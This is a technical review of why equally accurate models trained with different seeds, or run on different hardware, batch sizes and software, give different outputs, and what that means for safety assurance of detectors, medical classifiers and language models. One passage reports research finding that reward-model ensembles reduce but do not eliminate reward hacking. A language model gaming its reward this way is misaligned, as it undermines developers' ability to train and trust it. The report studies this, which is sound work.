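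The medical experiments used images closer to those a product would process. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their seeds. They gave similar results on photographs from camera types in the training data but different results on photographs from a new type. For two of these models, D'Amour and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with how often patients had the disease. The two models were almost identical on the camera types used in training and clearly different on the new one. A clinic that had chosen a referral threshold for one model could not safely reuse it for the other.

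The evidence from skin-condition classifiers is much weaker. The accuracy of retrained models appeared to vary more on some skin types than on the whole test set, but the statistical tests were exploratory and the p-values weak, so chance differences in small samples could explain the pattern.

In genomics, the arbitrary choice was which genetic variants to use. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a predictor can often replace one with another without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye that used different variants, then tested them on people of British ancestry, like those in the training data, and on people of other ancestries. The rank correlation between the predictors' performance in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Knowing which predictor performed best on the British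 group would therefore be almost no help in finding the best one for everyone else.

Similarly, models that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records with similar accuracy differed in how much they relied on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine more than kidney function. The random seed also affected how strongly language models associated occupations with men or women, even when their scores on the main task were similar.

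### How much of the spread is luck

Because test sets are finite, two equally good models will usually get different scores. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, argues that this accounts for nearly all the seed-to-seed variation on standard tests. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the best and worst scores differed by 1.4 points. High scores barely carried over to other pictures. When Jordan split the test set in two, the top quarter of networks on one half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other. Jordan estimates that the networks' true accuracies, over all the pictures the source could supply, have a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

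Those 60,000 networks make almost the same number of errors, but on different pictures. The similar totals help anyone comparing training methods, but are only partly reassuring about pedestrian safety. Of the networks, 36.2% classified one test picture correctly, and 60.7% another. The seed can therefore determine which pedestrians a detector misses even when it has no effect on how many it misses.

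Jordan also found that the result does not hold under distribution shift. Across 1,000 smaller ResNets, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. At that spread, a group of 50 runs would typically include two whose accuracy on sketches differed by more than a percentage point. Jordan reports that the cause is unknown.

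The same reasoning applies to the ResNet-50 experiment. If a model's errors on different pictures are independent, chance alone produces a standard deviation in accuracy of at most √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the average accuracy and n is the number of pictures. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 pictures, so the limit is about 0.19 percentage points at 75.9% accuracy and 0.18 points at 19.7%. Chance can explain the observed standard deviation of 0.11 points on ordinary pictures, but not the 2.4 points on pixelated ones, which is about 13 times the limit.

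Small stress tests are harder to interpret. For a yes-or-no decision, Jordan derives that the measured error rates of equally good models have a variance of roughly the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. With 50 night frames and an error rate of 4%, the standard deviation is two percentage points, or one frame. If one retrained detector misses one person and another misses three, an engineer has learned very little about whether the seed affects performance at night.

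### Medical and driving systems since 2025

Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained four models to grade diabetic eye disease, each with a different random seed. They measured agreement with reference grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement averaged 0.882 (standard deviation 0.009) on photographs from the training source and 0.410 (standard deviation 0.057) on a separate collection. Most of the drop was common to all four models, so better control of the seed would not have fixed the system. But on the new photographs, the models caught between 16% and 35% of the patients who needed referral, depending on the seed.

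A component's seed can also change the result of a larger system. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* examined a system in which a detector draws a box around a brain tumour and a second model traces the tumour inside the box. On scans from Africa, detectors that differed only in seed produced results as far apart as those of two competing systems when the task was to trace the tumour's core. For the whole tumour, the seed mattered far less than the choice of system. A retraining experiment can therefore show that the seed matters for one requirement but much less for another, even on the same scans.

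Seed effects make claims of improvement harder to support. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add them to the usual formula for the uncertainty in a comparison of two medical imaging models:

SE² = SE₀² + δ_A² + δ_B².

SE₀ is the uncertainty from the finite test set, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds for the two methods. Both standard deviations are set to one percentage point, a typical value in earlier studies. The uncertainty in the difference between the methods is then 1.4 points even with an infinitely large test set, for which SE₀ is zero. A method that measured one point better would have about a one in four chance of actually being worse.

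That estimate may be too pessimistic. The studies behind the one-point figure had between 16 and 188 test cases, so some of the apparent seed variation was probably the test-set sampling error that SE₀ already includes. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that the overall effect may shrink on larger test sets, but expect it could remain substantial within patient subgroups.

*CLOVER* (2026) reports that three seeds of a path-planning program for driving scored 94.488, 94.502 and 94.492 on the NAVSIM benchmark's standard test. This is good evidence of stability on that test, but it doesn't show that the three models would behave alike in other conditions, because underspecified pipelines also produce models that agree on the standard test.

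Collision rates look less steady across independent training runs. *PRISM* (2026) found high variance in them, although two runs per method are too few to show how large it is. It therefore compared planners mainly by how far their planned paths lay from the recorded ones. That is sensible for research, but an assessor cannot ignore the collision rate, because it is much closer to the safety requirement. Collisions are also rare enough that chance strongly affects the counts. *MOVER* (2026) counted between 18 and 31 collisions per model in 15,357 checks of planned positions, and treats the differences between its four models as statistically unresolved.

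### Larger models and better tests

The problem may fade as models and data sets grow, and some evidence from language models supports this. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) compared fifty training runs across five model sizes and found them highly consistent overall. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models trained with different seeds diverge early in training and later converge again, while smaller ones never reconverge.

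Fehlauer and colleagues found, however, that predictions converge less reliably for rare words than for common ones, and safety assessors are usually interested in rare cases. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured how far apart the output probabilities of models in the *PolyPythias* set were, and found that two of the ten largest models were much further from the rest. Both had sudden jumps in loss during training, so a developer could have spotted them from the training record.

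Those models had at most 410 million parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for models with three billion. Their average scores on a range of tasks varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds, but their scores on a specialised grammar test varied by 1.6. The measured effect of an extra training stage on that test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher with one run could have concluded that the stage either helped or hurt grammar.

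A larger model can be less stable. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further for a new task. Jordan fine-tuned a smaller and a larger version of the language model BERT 1,000 times each, and estimated that the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. Other researchers have proposed ways to reduce this instability, so it may reflect the training method more than the size. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their vision experiment with BiT, a larger network already trained on far more pictures. BiT did much better than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, but its scores on them still varied more between seeds than its scores on the ordinary test.

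Averages can also hide how much a safety training method depends on the seed. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested ways to stop bad behaviour that a language model learns in one setting from spreading to others. In one set of experiments, only one method worked with every seed. A developer who tried one of the other methods with a single seed that happened to work would have believed it was reliable.

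Better test sets are a more promising answer because they address the cause. If a developer adds enough foggy images to the training and test data, a detector that misses people in fog no longer belongs to F*. Like weighting errors in training, this works only for conditions the developer has thought of.

A test can also be easier than it appears if it reuses places from the training data. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compared driving programs trained on NAVSIM's original split, in which some training drives pass through the same places as test drives, with programs trained on a split that keeps the places separate. The original split raised one program's score by an average of 6.01 points (5.39 to 6.55, depending on which seeds were compared) and another's by 3.82 points (2.84 to 4.86). The inflation appeared with every pairing of seeds, so it comes from the test rather than from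 underspecification. Removing it gives a fairer score, but developers still can't tell from that score which of several equally good programs will behave well in fog.

### Attempts at a remedy

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, so the result depends less on any one seed. In the studies that Sanchez and colleagues collected, ensembles reduced the standard deviation between runs from 0.017 to 0.006 for outlining the prostate, and from 0.024 to 0.005 for one way of classifying lymph nodes. But stable results can still be wrong. For example, averaging the two epidemic peaks gives about 26%, which is too high if people are infectious for four days and too low if they are infectious for ten. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging has limits as a response to underspecification.

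A large ensemble that decides by majority vote will almost certainly miss a person whom only 36% of retrained detectors would find. If the car instead reacts when any one of five detectors reports someone, the chance of finding the person rises to 89%, but the car also reacts to every detector's false alarms.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. Twenty-five reward models had similar accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Reward models agreed less when they came from different initial training runs, so an ensemble whose members differ only in the last stage of training is less varied than its size suggests. However, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found substantial disagreement among ten reward models built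 from the same starting model, so disagreement within such an ensemble can still be a useful warning.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, try to remove the disagreement between equally accurate models. They correct examples whose labels no good model can predict, use validation data to find and fix biases near a given case, and adjust pairs of models that disagree there. The fixes for local bias require labelled data that resemble the case. They can help with an ambiguous figure in daylight, but not with one in fog if the data contain no fog.

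Another approach is to add knowledge that the data lack, as the doctors did by measuring how long patients stay infectious. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) builds clinicians' expectations into prediction models for prostate cancer and studies the effect at different degrees of underspecification. This approach suits models that use a few meaningful measurements, because a doctor can say whether a higher value should raise or lower the predicted risk. Nobody can write a comparable rule for the brightness of one pixel in a picture of a pedestrian.

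Developers can also train several models and keep the one that does best on the stress tests. On Jordan's evidence, choosing a seed by its score on the ordinary test is almost useless, because the lead disappears on new pictures. Choosing by a large stress test should work better, since the differences there are real. But it cannot do much about a weakness that all the models share. If the fifty ResNet-50 scores on pixelated pictures follow a bell curve, the best should be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, at around 25%, which means that even this model would get about three pictures in four wrong.

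These experiments do not need thousands of models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of models could closely match the level of disagreement among roughly two million, as long as the small set varied both the data and the model's parameters. The experiments used tabular data, so the numbers may not apply to camera images. The results still suggest that a developer who changes only the seed may underestimate how much equally accurate models from the same pipeline can disagree.

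### Evidence belongs to one set of weights

Test results for one set of weights are relevant to all the cars if a manufacturer copies those weights into a million of them. If it retrains the detector, the new weights are a different component, even if the code, pictures and held-out score are the same. Jordan's results suggest that the held-out score will usually carry over quite well to the new weights. The stress-test results may not, and the safety case relies on them for night, fog and a new camera.

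The manufacturer could try to assure the pipeline instead, by showing that nearly every detector it produces is acceptable. To be 95% confident that fewer than one retrained detector in twenty would fail a stress test, it would need 59 independently trained detectors that all passed. Ten passes would show, with the same confidence, only that the failure rate is below 26%. Even after 59 passes, the next detector could fail, so the manufacturer would still have to test the weights it intended to ship.

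Real updates usually change more than the seed. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six pairs of older and newer language models in which the newer model was better on average. They counted negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. In the five pairs of closely related models, the old models each solved 43 to 125 of a small set of programming problems. Each new model got 10 to 17 of its predecessor's solved problems wrong, a loss of at least 8% in every pair.

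Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that could identify these cases while the model was running, but none worked for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of cases back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they describe in detail, because it also undid some of the new model's improvements.

Image classifiers have the same problem. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips are most likely when developers add new categories, because the boundaries between the old ones move and leave smaller margins for error. It proposes a training method that preserves those margins. An update that teaches the braking system to recognise cyclists could therefore make it miss some pedestrians it previously recognised, and developers would not see this from a higher average score.

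Engineers can still use the hazard analysis, requirements and test pictures after retraining if the operational design domain has not changed. They have to run the tests again and recheck any setting they chose to suit the old detector. One such setting is the confidence level at which the car reacts to a possible pedestrian. The new detector may give different probabilities, as the two eye-disease models did on the new camera despite matching on the old ones. Engineers also have to recheck how the tracker copes with missed frames, because the new detector may miss the same number of frames but in longer runs.

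Repeating the tests also creates a risk, because a developer whose new detector fails can change the seed and try again. If an unfit detector has a 10% chance of passing by luck, five attempts give a 41% chance that at least one will pass. The best run can also easily become the main reported result. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* gives a score of 0.961 in its main table for detecting the parasite that causes Chagas disease. That was the highest score from five seeds, which averaged 0.934, though the paper reports all five and uses the average as its estimate of expected performance. An assessor who sees only the detector that passed needs to know how many others the developer trained, and needs new pictures to test it on.

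## Randomness and numerical non-determinism at inference

Even after a manufacturer has chosen and tested one set of weights, the same picture may produce different outputs. A detector might give a distant figure a score of 0.5000001 on the test bench and 0.4999999 in the car. If the car reacts only to scores above 0.5, it reacts in the first case but not the second. Such differences arise for two unrelated reasons. Some systems deliberately use random numbers, and nearly all do arithmetic with rounded numbers, so the result depends on how the computer organises the calculation.

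### Randomness by design

Language models are the best-known case of deliberate randomness. They produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model computes a score zᵢ for each candidate token, and the program turns these scores into probabilities with

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and draws a token at random. This is sampling, and T is its temperature. If the only two candidates score 2 and 1, the program picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At temperature 0 it always takes the highest-scoring token, a method known as greedy decoding.

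Image systems sometimes use dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units. Developers normally use it only in training, but some keep it on at inference, run the network on the same image several times, and treat the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

As in training, a seed determines the random numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) therefore describes sampling as reproducible if the seed, weights, input, decoding method and numerical environment all stay the same. An engineer can record the seed or turn sampling off. If sampling stays on with a fresh seed each time, a single good result is weak evidence even about the input tested. A model that handles an input correctly 90% of the time has about a one in three chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

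A typical pedestrian detector has neither sampling nor active dropout, so any variation in its output for the same picture is numerical.

### Three kinds of numerical variation

NVIDIA, whose graphics processors (GPUs) run many neural networks, calls a computation deterministic if repeated runs on the same input produce the same bits. This definition does not specify what else must stay the same, and there are three cases to distinguish.

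Run-to-run variation occurs when repeating a computation with the same program on the same machine gives different bits. Batch-to-batch variation occurs when the output for one input depends on how many other inputs the computer processes with it. Platform-to-platform variation occurs when two machines, or two versions of the software, give different bits for the same input.

A system can have one kind of reproducibility without the others. Most language-model servers give identical results for an identical set of requests, but the result for a given request can change if the number of requests changes. Many ordinary processors give the same result on every run, but the result can differ from one processor to another. NVIDIA therefore offers three settings in its library for adding up long lists of numbers: no guarantee, the same result on every run on one GPU, or the same result on different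 GPUs.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most non-integers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but not the next one. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 therefore rounds back to 2²⁴, and

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

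Floating-point addition is not associative, so the grouping of the terms can affect the sum. Double precision keeps 53 significant binary digits, so (1 + 2⁵³) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 1 + (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) gives 1. With 2²⁴ in place of 2⁵³, both groupings give 1.

Neural networks consist largely of long sums, in which each unit multiplies thousands of inputs by weights and adds the products. To save time, a GPU can divide one sum among several cores, which can change the result. For example, the exact sum of 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴ is 2. In single precision, one core adding the terms from left to right loses both ones to rounding and gets 0. If two cores add two terms each, the first gets 2²⁴ and the second gets −16,777,215, which together make 1. Both methods are legitimate, which is one reason a proof about the mathematical function may not cover the deployed program.

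Real networks rarely produce errors this large relative to the result, but many use less precise number formats. The bfloat16 format, common in language models, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 gives 256.

### From a busy server to a different answer

Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. On a shared server, the order can change even when nobody has changed the program.

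1. More people send requests, so the server groups more of them into each batch.
2. The software picks a kernel, a small program for the GPU, that suits the size of the batch. *Detent* (2026) lists several such choices, including how many pieces to split a sum into.
3. With a large batch, each core can add up the numbers for its own requests from start to finish. With a small one, many cores would have nothing to do, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines their partial sums.
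4. The different order rounds differently, and the model's scores change slightly.
5. If the two best tokens were nearly tied, they swap places. The new token then becomes part of the input for the next one, so the rest of the text can change too.

A small numerical difference can change which word a language model outputs when the top candidates have close probabilities, as they often do. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up. In another, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead of "know".

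*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) sets out this chain and traces the differences between runs to the changing number of other users, which an individual user can neither see nor control. It rejects the popular explanation that results differ because GPU cores work concurrently and add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Some kernels do work like this, but a language model typically runs without them, because programmers have found ways to avoid such additions with almost no loss of speed. When He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

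He also asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

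Work on image generators supports the same mechanism. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them with fixed prompts and seeds. Exact repeats gave identical images, but generating an image in a batch instead of alone changed nearly every one. In a further test on one model, the batch size stayed at eight while the other prompts and the position of the target prompt changed. The target image was identical in all 120 comparisons, but it always differed from the version generated alone. The image therefore depended on the batch size in that test, not on the content of the other requests.

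Timing can still affect outputs at an earlier stage, when the software chooses its algorithms. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran image classifiers on GPUs and found that 39 of 99 outputs changed between sessions. Before processing the first image, the software timed several algorithms for each layer, once each, and kept the fastest, so a momentary delay could change which one it chose. On one GPU, 33 sessions used six combinations of algorithms and produced four outputs. Once they controlled for these choices, every output was repeatable, so the finishing order of the cores was not the cause here either.

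### How much the answers change

Yuan and colleagues ran four language models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. In single precision, both standard deviations were zero.

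The 9-point figure is an extreme case. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. Reasoning models are also more susceptible because they write thousands of tokens before answering, and any of those tokens can change. On the competition, the two models that did not reason at length had standard deviations below 2 points.

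A model can produce different text on different hardware or serving software without changing its answer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on three types of GPU in bfloat16. Depending on the model and test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced text that differed between at least two of the GPUs. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a medical language model on a standard set-up with the same model on two GPUs running different serving software. On three sets of ordinary medical questions, 25%, 26% and 46% of the outputs differed. These figures measure how often outputs differed, not how often they were wrong or how many patients would have received different advice.

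Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that generate text by repeated refinement instead of one token at a time. On one reasoning test, changing the number of GPUs left the average accuracy the same to four decimal places, but individual answers differed in about 0.6% of comparisons. Some went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and in a safety-critical system it matters which answers change.

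Ordinary image classifiers are much steadier. Schlögl and colleagues ran theirs on 75 platforms and got up to 26 different sets of output scores for the same picture. The 64 platforms without GPUs always repeated their own results, but no model produced bit-identical scores on all of them, because the processors differed in how they grouped additions and how many cores shared the work. The chosen label rarely changed for natural pictures, though. On one picture of clothing, Intel and AMD processors both chose "shirt", with confidences that differed by 0.00000002. Schlögl and colleagues had to search for borderline inputs to get different labels. One was labelled a shirt on Intel, at 0.50000011, and a coat on AMD, at 0.49999996.

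### How often would the pedestrian detector flip?

A simple calculation gives a rough idea. Let N be the number of scores per hour that the detector compares with its threshold, f the density of scores near the threshold, and δ the size of the numerical deviation. Any score within δ of the threshold, on either side, could end up on the other side, so the expected number of such scores per hour is

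2Nfδ.

Suppose the camera delivers 30 frames a second, with one possible pedestrian in each. N is then 108,000. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, f is 1. With deviations of 10⁻⁶, about 0.2 frames an hour could flip, or one every five hours. Only about half of these would flip, because the deviation is as likely to push a score away from the threshold as across it.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The difference between the Intel and AMD processors on the ordinary clothing picture suggests that 10⁻⁶ is a cautious figure for single precision. A deviation of 10⁻³ would be more plausible for bfloat16, and would put 216 frames an hour at risk, or one every 17 seconds. The density could also be well above 1, because if a miss is serious enough to require a threshold near 5%, many scores for trees and lamp posts may lie close to that threshold.

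Cooper and colleagues tested the same reasoning on language models. They measured the gap between the two best tokens at each step and how much a change of GPU moved it, and used both to predict how many problems would produce different text. The median ratio of predicted to measured rates was 1.5, which is good agreement given that the rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%. The number of near-ties also shrank in proportion to the width of the gap, so ten times more precision gives about a tenth as many flips, but only exact agreement removes them all.

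Yashwanth (2025) found contrary evidence in a small experiment, reported in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, that multiplied random matrices 10,000 times and compared each input processed alone with the same input in a batch of 16. In bfloat16, the deviations were typically about 10⁻³. If they had been independent, a different score should have ranked highest in 1.36% of the trials, but this never happened. The deviations were partly correlated, and two scores that rise together stay in the same order. This helps less when a detector compares one score with a fixed threshold, because nothing cancels the shift. The experiment also covered only a single multiplication of random numbers, whereas Cooper and colleagues tested complete trained models.

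### When a flip matters

A flip is not necessarily an error. A figure that scores 0.5000001 is borderline, and camera noise will usually move its score by far more than 10⁻⁶ from one picture to the next. Flips also go in both directions, so they barely change the average miss rate.

The tracker gives further protection. If it links detections over several pictures and can bridge a gap, losing a single picture at 30 pictures a second delays the system by at most 33 milliseconds, in which a car at 70 km/h travels 65 centimetres. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), an engineer's account of running neural networks through Android's programming interface, likewise describes detection and classification as fairly insensitive to small numerical changes.

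A system that makes one decision from one image has no such protection. If a clinic photographs a patient's eye once and refers everyone above a threshold, a borderline patient's referral may depend on which computer the clinic uses. Systems that feed their output back into their input are even more exposed, because one changed token can alter everything after it. In one of Conde and colleagues' examples, an image generator produced a scoreboard with the right digits when the request was processed alone, but with wrong digits when it was processed in a batch. Most of the images that changed were as good as the originals.

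Someone may also create borderline inputs deliberately. Wang and colleagues searched for small changes to medical images that left the answer correct on one GPU but made it wrong on two or four. They succeeded for 21% to 43% of images with two image-only models, and for 32% to 98% with three models that handle images and text. Because the search was deliberate, these rates don't indicate how often the answer for an ordinary image would change with the number of GPUs. Running only the most sensitive layers at higher precision reduced the search's average success rate on two GPUs from 56% to 21%.

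### What repeatability costs

The batch-invariant kernels developed by He slowed the server down. A smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software and 42 seconds with the better of two deterministic versions. Determinism can also slow down requests that don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Total throughput fell by 56% because all 11 had to go through the slower kernels. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, *LLM-42* instead proposes generating text quickly, checking it against a deterministic replay, and going back if the two disagree.

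Other methods keep the shape of the batch constant without changing the kernels. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a standard size so that variation in batch size does not change the order of addition. This requires kernels whose output for a request does not depend on its position in the batch or on the contents of the other requests, a weaker condition than batch invariance. The later *BlockLock* (2026) also keeps the batch shape constant.

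| Method | What stays the same | Reported effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab | Order of addition at any batch size | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| Batch-invariant kernels, as measured in *BlockLock* | Order of addition at any batch size | More than twice the delay |
| Fixed batch shape, *BlockLock* | Shape of the work | 5.4% to 6.9% more delay |
| Strictest setting for sums, NVIDIA | Result of a sum on different GPUs | 20% to 30% more time for large sums |
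| Fixed order on all GPUs, Cooper and colleagues | Results of the layers that do most of the arithmetic | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier single-precision method |

Most of the rows come from different models and machines, so the methods can't be ranked from the table. The two *BlockLock* rows come from the same comparison, in which a fixed batch shape added far less overhead than batch-invariant kernels.

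A car can avoid most of this overhead because it can process the same number of pictures every time. Batch size could still vary inside the detector if it cut out every possible pedestrian and classified the cut-outs together. One person's score would then depend slightly on the number of other cut-outs. Padding the batch to a fixed size would solve that.

Speed matters more in the car than on the server. At 30 pictures a second, the detector has 33 milliseconds to process each one. If a deterministic version took 40 milliseconds instead of 20, the car would have to continually skip pictures to prevent a flip that might happen once in nine hours.

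The manufacturer also has to control how it prepares the network for the car's chip. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds* explains that TensorRT, the company's tool for this job, times alternative algorithms and keeps the fastest combination. When two take almost the same time, system noise can determine which one is kept, so preparing the same weights twice will typically not give bit-identical results. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Is TensorRT inference deterministic/reproducibile?* adds that a finished build should give the same output whenever it gets the same input. A manufacturer can therefore build once, test that build and copy it to every car with the same chip.

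### Are learned components inherently non-deterministic?

Learning does not in itself make a component non-deterministic, although people often describe machine-learned components that way, and the description fits a language model that samples its words on a shared server. Once training ends, the weights are constants, and the model is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons. With the same machine, software and batch size, and with any random seed fixed, its outputs can be identical to the last bit. The 1,000 identical answers that He obtained are one example. Fang and colleagues also got identical results when they repeated runs under fixed conditions, and one of the image generators that Conde and colleagues tested gave the same images at every batch size in two of its three number formats.

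Conventional software can also be numerically non-deterministic. Intel's *Floating Point Conditional Numerical Reproducibility on CPU and GPU* describes a mathematical library that engineers can use with or without machine learning. Its standard reproducible mode guarantees identical results only within a single executable and with a constant number of threads. Learned components are more prone to the problem in practice because they do far more arithmetic, often in low-precision formats, on chips that reorder operations for speed.

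Determinism makes a detector's test results repeatable, but it does not make the detector more accurate. If a bit-exact detector misses a person in fog, it will miss that person every time it gets the same image, in every car that uses it. Determinism also does not make the detector predictable, because changing a few pixels can still change the output. An assessor who knows that a component is deterministic still needs to know whether its test results are good.

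### What determinism buys

Bit-exact inference is most immediately useful in regression testing, where engineers rerun old tests after a change to check that nothing else has changed. Suppose an update to the camera software should not affect the detector. If inference is bit-exact, engineers can run 10,000 stored pictures through the old and new versions, and even a one-bit difference in the outputs reveals an unintended effect. Otherwise they have to allow a tolerance, and they will miss any real change smaller than that.

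Testers also have to make sure that the inputs are the same. Cooper and colleagues found that one language model's standard prompt included the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, GPUs seemed to give different results on up to 37.6% of problems solely because the date had changed.

A second use is comparing redundant channels. Two computers in the car can run the same detector on the same picture, and a comparator can check that they agree, for instance to catch a hardware fault, although agreement does not show that the detector is right. If both are bit-exact, any difference indicates a problem. If their scores deviate by 10⁻⁶, a comparator that checks only whether each has found a pedestrian will raise a false alarm about once every nine hours. Engineers can compare the scores with a tolerance instead, but small faults may then go unnoticed. They may have to use a tolerance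 if the two computers have different chips, which is a sensible precaution against a design flaw in one of them.

Replay is the third use. When a car fails to brake, engineers want to feed the recorded pictures back through the detector to see what it did. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* describes exact replay as important for auditing a car's decisions, but warns that keeping track of every driver version takes considerable effort. For the detector in the calculation above, an inexact replay would usually be good enough, because the chance of any particular frame flipping is about one in a million. For a language model in bfloat16, a replay on a different GPU or at a different batch size could easily produce a different chain of reasoning from the one that led to the decision.

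## Effects of hardware, software stack and operating environment

Exogenous deployment effects are differences in behaviour that come from the hardware, software stack or operating environment rather than from the model's weights. For example, two cars can carry detectors with identical weights and still respond differently to the same pedestrian.

Let f be the trained model as a mathematical function. In the car, a camera c turns a scene s into a picture c(s). The deployed program g, which is the model as it runs on particular hardware and software, then produces

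y = g(c(s))

after a delay d. Ideally g computes f exactly. An exogenous effect changes c, g, d or the mix of scenes that the car meets, while f stays the same.

Developers often test a trained model on a workstation but ship an executable program built from it. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) therefore asks for separate evidence that the trained model performs as required and that the executable program still does.

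### Four cases at the boundary

A dirty lens changes c, because the same person standing in the same place no longer gets a box and the cause lies outside the model. An engineer could reasonably call this bad input and say that the component has not changed, since the program responds to a smeared picture exactly as it always would have.

The clearest case is an update to the graphics driver, the software through which programs use the chip, which changes g. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that checks a language model's answers by running the model again and comparing the bytes. To make the bytes match, the service has to fix the GPU type, driver version and toolkit version, and lock the chip's clock speed. A new driver may change only the order of some additions, which rarely matters to a detector, but developers can't know that without checking.

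A hot chip lowers its clock speed to prevent damage, which changes only the delay d and leaves every output correct. The brake controller needs the output in time, so the definition of behaviour has to include the delay as well as the output for a given input.

A new type of road user is the hardest case to classify. When electric scooters arrive in a city, nothing in the car changes, and the detector would have given the same output for the same image on the day it left the factory. The scooters expose a weakness that comes from the training data. The case still belongs in this section because test results from before the scooters arrived no longer reflect the car's operating conditions.

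Engineers can tell these cases apart by replaying the recorded picture on a reference computer that runs the original model.

| Change | What it alters | Replay on the reference computer |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | Picture | Same error |
| New graphics driver | Program | Output may differ from the car's |
| Hot chip | Delay | Same output, but the car got it late |
| Scooter rider | Mix of scenes | Same error |

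Someone who looks at the picture can then distinguish the dirty lens from the scooter.

### The camera

A camera can change in ways that no person would notice. Suppose one unit in the network's first layer multiplies a brightness value by 0.5, subtracts 30, and outputs zero if the result is negative. A brightness of 100 gives an output of 20. If a replacement camera produces pictures that are 20% darker, the brightness drops to 80 and the output falls by half, to 10. Thousands of other units shift by different amounts. Developers can add a step that evens out brightness, but a new camera may also differ in colour, sharpness or noise. The eye-disease models that disagreed only on photographs from a new type of camera were exposed to a change of this sort.

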